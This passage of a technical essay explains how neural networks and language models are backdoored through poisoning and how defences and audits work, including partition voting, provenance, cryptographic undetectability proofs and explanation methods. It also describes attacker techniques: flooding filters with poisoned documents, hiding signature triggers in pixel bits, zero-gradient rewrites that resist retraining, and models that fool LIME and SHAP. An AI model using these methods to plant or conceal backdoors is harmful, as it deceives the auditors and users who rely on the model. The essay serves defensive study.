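With 5 per cent poison and a shift of 10σ, the variance along the direction of the shift is 5.75σ², so that direction stands out. With a shift of 2σ, the variance is 1.19σ², which is easy to miss in real data because some directions naturally vary more than others.

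An adaptive attacker therefore tries to make D small. One way is to include some images that have the trigger and their correct labels. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone, and the activity of the poisoned images moves closer to that of the clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues describe several families of defence, each with an assumption that an attacker can break or that real data may not satisfy:

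| Assumption | Defence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal activity | Remove outliers | The attacker makes the activity look ordinary |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | Search for such triggers | The attacker uses a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Remove examples that do not help | The attacker poisons images but keeps correct labels |
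| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Train so that rare features have little influence | Real tasks depend on rare features |

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on images with that feature changes when the training set contains one more example of it, and they remove the examples that support the strongest feature. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a detector would have no basis for singling out the trigger. This is reasonable as a definition, but an attacker could choose a weaker trigger that still works.

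An attacker can also get past an imperfect text filter by planting more documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to work, planting 2,500 defeats a filter that catches 90 per cent of them.

### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to guarantee an answer without detecting any poison. They divide the training data into slices, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Each example's slice depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of slices. Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes only one slice, which can change at most one vote.

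Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 180 for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit 100" and 30 for other signs. The worst an attacker can do with one example is to move a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit 100", which narrows the lead of 140 by 2. After 70 insertions or deletions the result is 110 to 110. If the rule for ties favours "stop sign", the answer is certain to withstand 70 changes, and otherwise 69. In general the number is

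⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

with 1 subtracted from the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to another slice.

This is a certificate for one answer, and it does not depend on how the models work or what the poison looks like. A developer whose data may already be poisoned can use it in reverse. If the attacker made no more than 70 changes, clean data would have led to the same answer, though the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also protects against backdoors if adding the trigger to an input would not fool models trained on clean data. A sticker designed as an adversarial input could still fool the models without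 any poisoning.

This lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

| Test images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
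| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 200 photographs and is right 35 per cent of the time, so a vote of 180 to 40 would be unusual. Using more models doesn't help here, because each one becomes less accurate and their votes become more scattered.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi train every model on all the images without their labels, and divide only the labels among the models. With 400 models on the traffic signs, accuracy was 95.8 per cent and half of the test images were certified against 176 changed labels. This method suits a hospital that trusts its scans but not the contractor who labels them, though it gives no guarantee against someone who can add scans.

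*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by training several models on each example. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if even the most efficient learner needs n examples to answer correctly, then no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If that is true, partition voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Much better guarantees would then have to come from larger data sets or from learners that need fewer examples.

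This certificate is hard to scale to large language models. With k models, it can cover at most k/2 inserted documents, so tolerating 250 takes at least 500 models. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues equally among 500 models would give each 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

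### Certificates that follow the training

Partition voting assumes that a single bad example can change a model's vote in any way the attacker likes. A certificate could be stronger if it accounted for how training responds to the data. This is hard because each possible attack leads to a different trained network, and there are too many to train them all.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, produced the first certificate of this kind for neural networks. They use a result about networks with infinitely wide layers. With a suitable loss, training such a network gives the same classifier as a support vector machine, an older method that makes its decisions from the similarity between a new example and each training example. The outcome of training then satisfies a known set of equations.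 The proof has three steps:

1. Calculate how far the permitted changes to the data can raise or lower each similarity.
2. Replace the training procedure with the equations that its result must satisfy.
3. Search for the lowest score the correct answer could get under these limits. If it is above zero, no permitted attack changes the answer.

The third step is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which efficient commercial software exists. With m labelled examples, it has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, of which 2m are yes-or-no choices. Twenty examples give 541 variables, including 40 yes-or-no choices, while the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would give 2.5 billion, including 100,000 yes-or-no choices. Gosch and colleagues therefore worked with small problems, such as sorting scientific papers by subject with 10 to 20 labelled papers per class.

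Their certificates can prove some answers safe even when an attacker alters every labelled example, as long as each change is small. Partition voting cannot handle such attacks, because an attacker who alters every example can change every vote. But the certificates' guarantee is certain only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network with h units in its narrowest layer, it holds only with high probability, and the output can differ from the infinitely wide network's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to ln h/√h. That ratio is 0.22 for 1,000 units and still 0.014 for a million, so the theorem's "sufficiently wide" network may be wider than anyone would build.

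Several groups have since extended this approach. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) works with ordinary gradient descent and calculates limits on the weights that training could reach under any permitted attack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers, without the safety margin of approximate limits. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) combines the two lines of work for attacks on labels.

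### Knowing where the data came from

If neither inspection nor proof can show that a large data set is free of poisoned examples, it helps to know who supplied it. A supplier can sign each file cryptographically, which makes any later change detectable. The developer can then log which files went into training, in what order and with which software and settings. If the training is also reproducible, an auditor can repeat it and check that it produces the same weights. Training normally involves random choices, so making it reproducible takes some care. Levine and Feizi needed reproducible training for their proof, and achieved it by sorting the examples and fixing the starting point of the random number generator.

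These records prove that a network came from particular data, but not that the data are harmless. A signature on a copy of Wikipedia shows that nobody has altered the copy since it was signed, but an editor may have inserted poison before then. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. Repeating the training on poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer could follow the prescribed procedure and still plant a backdoor through the choice of random numbers, so those numbers should come from a source the trainer doesn't control.

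Provenance records supply some of the outside knowledge that Khaddaj and colleagues argue is needed. Lists of numbers from a model with an unwanted trait look like any other lists, but a record of which model produced them would warn the developer. Records could also strengthen partition voting. If the developer assigned examples to slices by signed source instead of by pixel values, all the data from one supplier would end up in one slice, and a malicious supplier could change only one vote, however many examples they sent. The same proof applies, with suppliers in place of examples. This method would give little protection for text from the open web, where one attacker can pose as many sources or write under the name of a trusted one.

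## Can a backdoor be found by examining the weights?

Training records help only buyers who can obtain and trust them. Many buyers receive a finished network and little else. They can read every weight and analyze the network with any software, but it is not obvious that any efficient procedure can use the weights to tell whether the network has a backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, so even honest runs on the same data end with different weights, and an examiner cannot compare a suspect network with a single correct one. Cryptographers therefore describe the task as a game. A referee tosses a coin to choose between an honest trainer and a dishonest one, and passes the resulting network to the examiner. The examiner runs a program on it and answers "honest" or "backdoored". The program's success is measured by

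advantage = |Pr("backdoored" for a backdoored network) − Pr("backdoored" for an honest one)|

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and perfect detection an advantage of 1. The two kinds of network are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that for every c, the advantage is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough, so 2⁻ⁿ is small enough but 1/n¹⁰ is not. An examiner with unlimited time could try every possible trigger, so the definition covers only efficient programs, a restriction that encryption also depends on.

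### A signature hidden in the input

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved one theorem about examiners who can only query the model and another about examiners who have its weights.

The query-access theorem applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a message's signature, which is a short string. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can efficiently produce a valid one without the secret key, even after seeing many valid signatures.

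The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. The check reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. For example, a 512-bit signature would fit into the last binary digit of 512 of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph of a stop sign, changing each of them by at most one brightness step. The check overrides the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. An ordinary photograph almost never contains a valid signature, so the network's accuracy is the same as before.

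An examiner would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Testing therefore cannot reveal it, even with inputs constructed by gradient search, and even if the examiner can read the weights and knows the public key. Someone who has collected many signed photographs still cannot sign a new one, whereas anyone who notices that a yellow note fools a sign reader can use the same trigger.

However, an examiner with white-box access might recognise the part of the network that verifies signatures. For some signature schemes this part needs only four layers, so it could be small compared with the rest of a large network, but the paper does not prove that it can be concealed.

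### A secret in the random weights

The theorem about examiners with the weights covers a much narrower class, random Fourier feature networks. These have one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the output weights w. The answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input and gᵢ is the list of random weights for unit i. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list of numbers s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, every term changes sign and the answer flips.

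Along the direction of s, the backdoored weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, while honest weights are spread smoothly. An examiner who knew s would see this at once. Without s, any efficient program that could tell the two apart could also solve problems about finding short distances in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have built new encryption standards on them. If they are right, the theorem implies that no efficient method of inspection can find the backdoor in this class of network, including searching for spectral signatures and analysis with sparse autoencoders. This holds even if the trainer also reveals the random numbers. A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

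The result also limits what anyone can verify about robustness. Suppose the honest training method always produced networks without adversarial inputs. In the backdoored versions, every input would have an adversarial version nearby. No efficient check of the weights could distinguish the honest networks from the backdoored ones, because such a check would detect the backdoor.

The paper leaves open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights would survive if all the layers were trained, as they are in most networks in use. Anyone who obtains an input and its altered version can also find the secret s by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for the cosine networks, an attacker without s can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than s provides, so the backdoor is well hidden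 but gives its owner little that others could not obtain.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to disguise the signature check, which works for any classifier, from examiners who have the weights. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of rewriting programs. If two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, no efficient examiner can tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

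That guarantee alone is not enough, because a backdoored program behaves differently from an honest one on the triggers. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret into a long string that looks random, can solve this problem. Suppose both programs contain a password check. The honest program compares the stretched password with a truly random string. Almost certainly no password produces that string, so the check never succeeds and the program behaves as it would without it. The backdoored program uses a string that one password does produce. The two strings look alike, and obfuscation hides that the honest program's check never succeeds.

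The theorem holds for neural networks in general, and the attacker can start from a finished network without interfering in its training. Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to language models. Text has no low-order digits in which to put a signature, so they use steganography, which hides messages inside other messages.

This theorem uses a weaker notion of undetectability, though. It compares the backdoored network with an honest network that has been obfuscated in the same way, whereas the earlier theorems compare it with a normally trained network. A seller might obfuscate a network for an innocent reason, such as protecting trade secrets, but a buyer who expects an ordinary network could recognize and reject an obfuscated one. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that this type of obfuscation is still far from practical.

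### Backdoors that even unlimited computing could not reliably detect

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a different kind of result, for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of normally distributed random numbers, which training leaves fixed, and outputs far fewer numbers than it receives.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two inputs by more than a limited factor.
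- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as brightness values.

The trainer first chooses a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws the random table A so that Az is very close to zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so x and x + z look almost the same to all the later layers. The backdoor therefore gives its owner pairs of distant inputs with unusually close outputs. "Distant" refers to straight-line distance. In a photograph, every number changes by one step, which adds up to a distance of about 388 although a person would hardly notice it. The owner can use a larger multiple of z for a visible change.

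The owner cannot choose the output, so they cannot use z to make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit. The backdoor could still cause harm in a system that relies on different inputs having different outputs. Even there, z does not make one person's face match another's, because the altered picture is the original plus a pattern that looks like noise. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove authorship of a network and anyone can check the claim with two queries.

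The backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks contain such pairs too. For a fixed z, each row of an honest table gives a normally distributed result with standard deviation √n. The chance that this result lies within κ√n of zero is about 0.8κ when κ is small. With m rows and 2ⁿ possible lists z, the expected number of lists that work for every row is

2ⁿ × (0.8κ)ᵐ

This exceeds 1 unless κ is below about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). The honest trainer's table therefore almost certainly has suitable lists, but finding one that comes anywhere near as close to zero would require solving hard lattice problems. The dishonest trainer knows one because they chose the list before the table. Choosing the table this way slightly favours tables with many suitable lists, but the number of such lists varies little between tables, so the effect on the weights is small.

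The total variation distance between two random processes is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It limits the advantage of every examiner, even one with unlimited computing power. Here the distance is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. If the first layer reduced a photograph's n = 150,528 numbers to m = 388, this bound would be about 0.05, and the best examiner would be right at most about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An advantage of this size is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can roughly achieve it.

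The demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues is further from the theory. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that turns 784 numbers into 256. For those sizes √(m/n) is 0.57, large enough that an examiner might often tell planted layers from honest ones, but they did not calculate the actual distance. In a separate test of first layers alone, with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted list brought Az to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less. The best of three search algorithms found no list that brought it below 0.03. But honest tables of that size almost never have a list that brings Az so close to zero, so an examiner with unlimited time could recognise the planted ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient examiner could.

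The conditions on the later layers exclude ordinary ReLU units and any later layer that reduces the number of values, such as the final layer of most classifiers. The test network therefore produced a numerical description of each picture, and a separate classifier used it to name the item of clothing. Other recent work, such as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), extends claims of computational hardness towards the pre-trained image classifiers in ordinary use.

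### Backdoors that someone might still find

These theorems establish that a skilled and malicious trainer can build some backdoors that no efficient examiner can detect, but not that all backdoors are undetectable. A crude trigger planted by poisoning may leave a separate cluster in the network's activity, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* predicts that most such attacks are detectable for this reason. The theorems also do not apply to accidental faults, because these are not designed to resemble a hard lattice problem.

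*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. If an attacker uses 250 labelled examples to teach a network which inputs are triggers, a defender with 250 such examples can run the same training procedure and get a network that applies the same rule with the same error rates. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker cannot teach it to the network either.

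Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but when it depended on a key that is cryptographically hard to recover, both stayed at chance. The defender reconstructs the rule from inputs already known to be triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident, so Kaneko's theorem does not help a buyer who has no triggers and wants to know whether a backdoor exists.

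### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An operator might only need to recognise a trigger when someone uses it, rather than judge the whole network in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this task as another game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f that gives yes-or-no answers. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

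Suppose a backdoor alters a function's output on a fraction ε of inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function and fit a new function to them. The sample has roughly an 80 per cent chance of containing none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs on the suspect input. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

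This works almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. So for a network with 100 million weights, the guarantee applies only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in 100 million inputs. A signature backdoor easily meets that condition, because hardly any inputs carry a valid signature.

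The main obstacle to defending against backdoors is computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. Large enough neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so under the same assumption no efficient defence can work for all networks. The networks that ordinary training produces might be easier to defend, but nobody has proved that.

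For decision trees with random binary inputs, detecting a backdoor by reading the tree is much faster than learning a new function. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint more than 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs generally has to be that deep, so the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks about an input. Christiano and colleagues know of few defences of this type and have none for neural networks.

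Assuming a random trigger also favors the defender. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do this could easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

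The method comes from research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds two numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the majority answer over many choices of u is almost certain to be correct. The program never receives x and y together, so an error planted on that pair has no effect.

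Suppose a model predicts a number, the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, such as a ball. To get a prediction for an input x*, the buyer draws two random points on a line through x*, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two outputs to x*. The buyer repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will usually be accurate on it. The median is therefore close to the value at x* of a reference function that does not depend on the seller, whichever input the attacker targeted.

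The number of queries does not grow with the input dimension n, and the buyer needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n of them. However, the method amplifies the model's errors. In many dimensions, random points lie far from x* but close to each other along the line, so a small error in either answer becomes a large one at x*. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the model must be accurate to δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For a photograph made up of 150,528 numbers, the model's error must be about three million times smaller than δ. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a refined method reduces this amplification somewhat. For polynomials of degree d, the amplification is much worse and grows roughly as (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2.

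Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to produce a complete clean model for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a small decision tree can solve, if the inputs are evenly distributed strings of bits. All these guarantees depend on the task and its inputs, but the only assumption about the model is its average accuracy, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The existing theorems do not cover a road-sign reader, because the labels of road signs are not a linear function of pixel values and photographs are not evenly spread over a convex region.

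Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input requires weaker assumptions about the task, but it protects only against triggers smaller than the noise. A seller who knows how much noise the buyer will add can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger.

### What a buyer can conclude

If a scan finds a backdoor, the buyer has good reason to reject the network, but a scan that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of backdoor it can detect. Access to the weights is not in itself evidence that the network was made without a backdoor. The buyer also cannot rely on further training to remove one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that the gradient of every loss is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. An examiner might notice the zero gradients, but a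 buyer who only retrained the network and tested its accuracy could miss them.

Stronger evidence would have to come from the training itself. The seller could supply a cryptographic proof of having run an agreed procedure on agreed data. Either the buyer would have to supply the random numbers, or several parties, at least one of them honest, would have to generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The buyer also has to specify the procedure, which is difficult for someone who is paying for the seller's expertise.

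## Can explanations of single decisions serve as security evidence?

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor by searching the weights could examine the network's decisions one at a time. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For photographs, software usually displays the scores as a heat map. If the network reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 100, for example, an attribution method might trace the error to a yellow note on the sign.

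### How the scores are calculated

Take a toy version of the backdoored sign reader with two inputs, o for a red octagon and n for a yellow note, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Its score for "speed limit 100" is

score = 0.2n + 0.8on

An octagon alone scores 0, a note alone scores 0.2, and the two together score 1. How much of that 1 is due to the note?

The simplest method computes the gradient of the score with respect to each input. When both features are present, the gradient is 1 for the note and 0.8 for the octagon.

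LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only query access. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The sum's weights are the explanation. In this example, suppose the copies lack the octagon, the note or both, and each missing feature halves a copy's influence. The note then gets a weight of 0.73 and the octagon 0.53.

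SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also works by queries. It applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. The score of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when only those inputs are known. This amounts to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the difference that j makes. In the toy model, let any input outside S count as absent. Both weights are then ½:

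note: ½(0.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.6

octagon: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.4

The scores add up to 1, the difference in output between this sign and one with neither feature. But removing the note would lower the output by 1 rather than 0.6, so a Shapley score does not predict what happens when an input changes. With 20 inputs, each score is an average over 524,288 sets, so SHAP software usually estimates it from a sample of them.

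### Finding bugs with heat maps

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped many heat maps by similarity and found classifiers that relied on tags printed on the photographs. An ordinary test can miss such a shortcut, because the test photographs often carry the same tags. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (2024), a systematic review of attacks on explanations, describes a later method that also combines the heat maps within each group to show which regions are responsible. This approach can also expose a crude backdoor, such as the one triggered by yellow notes on stop signs in Berghoff and colleagues' example, provided some of the images contain the trigger.

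Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from industry, testing and certification bodies, and applied research for *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a white paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that makes the case for using explanation tools in certification. The experts had successfully used these tools to find errors, check whether a model was plausible during development and understand their data. Some argued that certifiers should accept explanations as additional evidence for human examiners to weigh, because these uses serve the main purpose of safety work, which is to find faults early. Others expected little benefit because the methods were not robust or complete enough. The white paper rates the methods' potential for reliable statements about safety as low, and notes that finding some biases does not guarantee the absence of others.

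Fresz and colleagues also point out that certification examiners check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but assume that the evidence is correct. With explanation tools, a manufacturer could submit false evidence in good faith. Either manufacturers would have to vouch for the explanations, which they can hardly do at present, or certifiers would have to become experts in how the tools work.

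### Heat maps that survive the loss of the weights

A heat map is useful for debugging only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

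Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values during the computation, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines objects.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the map, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The bird stayed visible because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on black, for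 example, every background pixel equals the black baseline and scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit always appears.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this by showing that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The original tests are therefore not a good reason to prefer either method in general. They do show that a convincing saliency map is weak evidence, since a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network could also look the same for a clean and a tampered one.

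### Which explanation is right?

The methods also disagree with each other. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four of them to a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Plain gradients ranked a measure of family history first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes.

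These methods can disagree even when every calculation is correct. In the toy sign reader, the note scores 1, 0.73 or 0.6 depending on the method, because one method uses tiny changes, another uses nearby copies, and the third uses every order in which the inputs can be added. A developer looking for bugs can try several methods and investigate whatever looks suspicious. But if a certifier accepts any recognised method, a developer with something to hide can submit the most flattering result.

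### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of feature attribution methods can fail at questions people commonly use them to answer. These include whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease and whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan.

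The theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, it gives each input the score that input would get if its function were the whole model.

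Now choose one input and a range around its current value, and take two different ways in which the output might behave as that input moves through the range. For example, the output might rise or fall. A user knows only the attribution scores and must decide which behaviour the model has. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is true, and the sensitivity the probability when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then for every decision rule,

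specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the chosen range and that the class of possible models is rich enough, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

An example with one pixel shows why. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal f(0.5) − f(0), where f(x) is the model's output at brightness x. One model outputs 2x, so its output rises from 0 at black to 1 at brightness 0.5 and is still rising there. Another model's output rises from 0 at black to 1.2 at brightness 0.3, then falls, passing through 1 at brightness 0.5. The pixel's score is 1 for both models, but brightening it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. In general, whatever a model does near the input, someone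 can change its behaviour elsewhere to produce any desired score.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved than the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and asked both kinds of question about them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the questions concerned single pixels and people usually read heat maps by region. However, the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

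*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility proof, showing that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model many times. For example, a developer can test whether a watermark matters by changing it and checking how the output changes. For small enough changes, the plain gradient also gives a reliable answer. An honest developer loses little by working this way, but has to suspect the watermark before testing for it.

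### When the developer may cheat

An auditor has a harder task than a developer looking for bugs, because the auditor may be dealing with someone who wants the explanation to look harmless. Fresz and colleagues mention a court case in which explanation methods helped establish whether the way an algorithm used by the travel site Trivago worked had been deliberately misrepresented.

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attackers who manipulate the input, the model or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. An attacker who changes only the input can alter an image slightly so that the heat map changes but the answer does not. This is possible because a gradient map depends on how steeply the output changes around an input, and two nearly identical inputs can have the same output but very different gradients. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of more than 70 papers by Pachl,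 Langer and colleagues, gives the example of a CT scan on which the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, so that a radiologist takes a biopsy from the wrong place.

Someone who controls training can build the deception into the weights by rewarding the network for both accurate answers and the desired explanations. Researchers have made networks that swap the explanations of two classes or give the same explanation for every input. Other networks do this only when a trigger is present. An auditor who receives the weights and computes the heat maps independently still gets the false ones. These attacks also undermine defences that rely on explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger report that such attacks can bypass Februus, which uses GradCAM to locate backdoor triggers.

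*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can decide real cases on one basis while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless factors. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs, which often combine values in ways that no real record does. A model that can detect these inputs can process them differently. For example, a lender's model could decide real applications by the applicant's sex and artificial ones by an irrelevant detail, and LIME and SHAP would then attribute its decisions to that detail. The same trick could work against the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend if the altered records look artificial.

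According to Pachl and colleagues, most published attacks on explanations require the attacker to know the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Few outsiders know all of this, but a dishonest developer does. These attacks are therefore less of a risk for a hospital that trusts its supplier than for a regulator that does not trust the supplier.

LIME and SHAP also cannot reveal the signature backdoors described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Both methods only query the network, so they give the same explanations for a backdoored network and its clean counterpart, even if the seller makes no attempt to manipulate the explanations.

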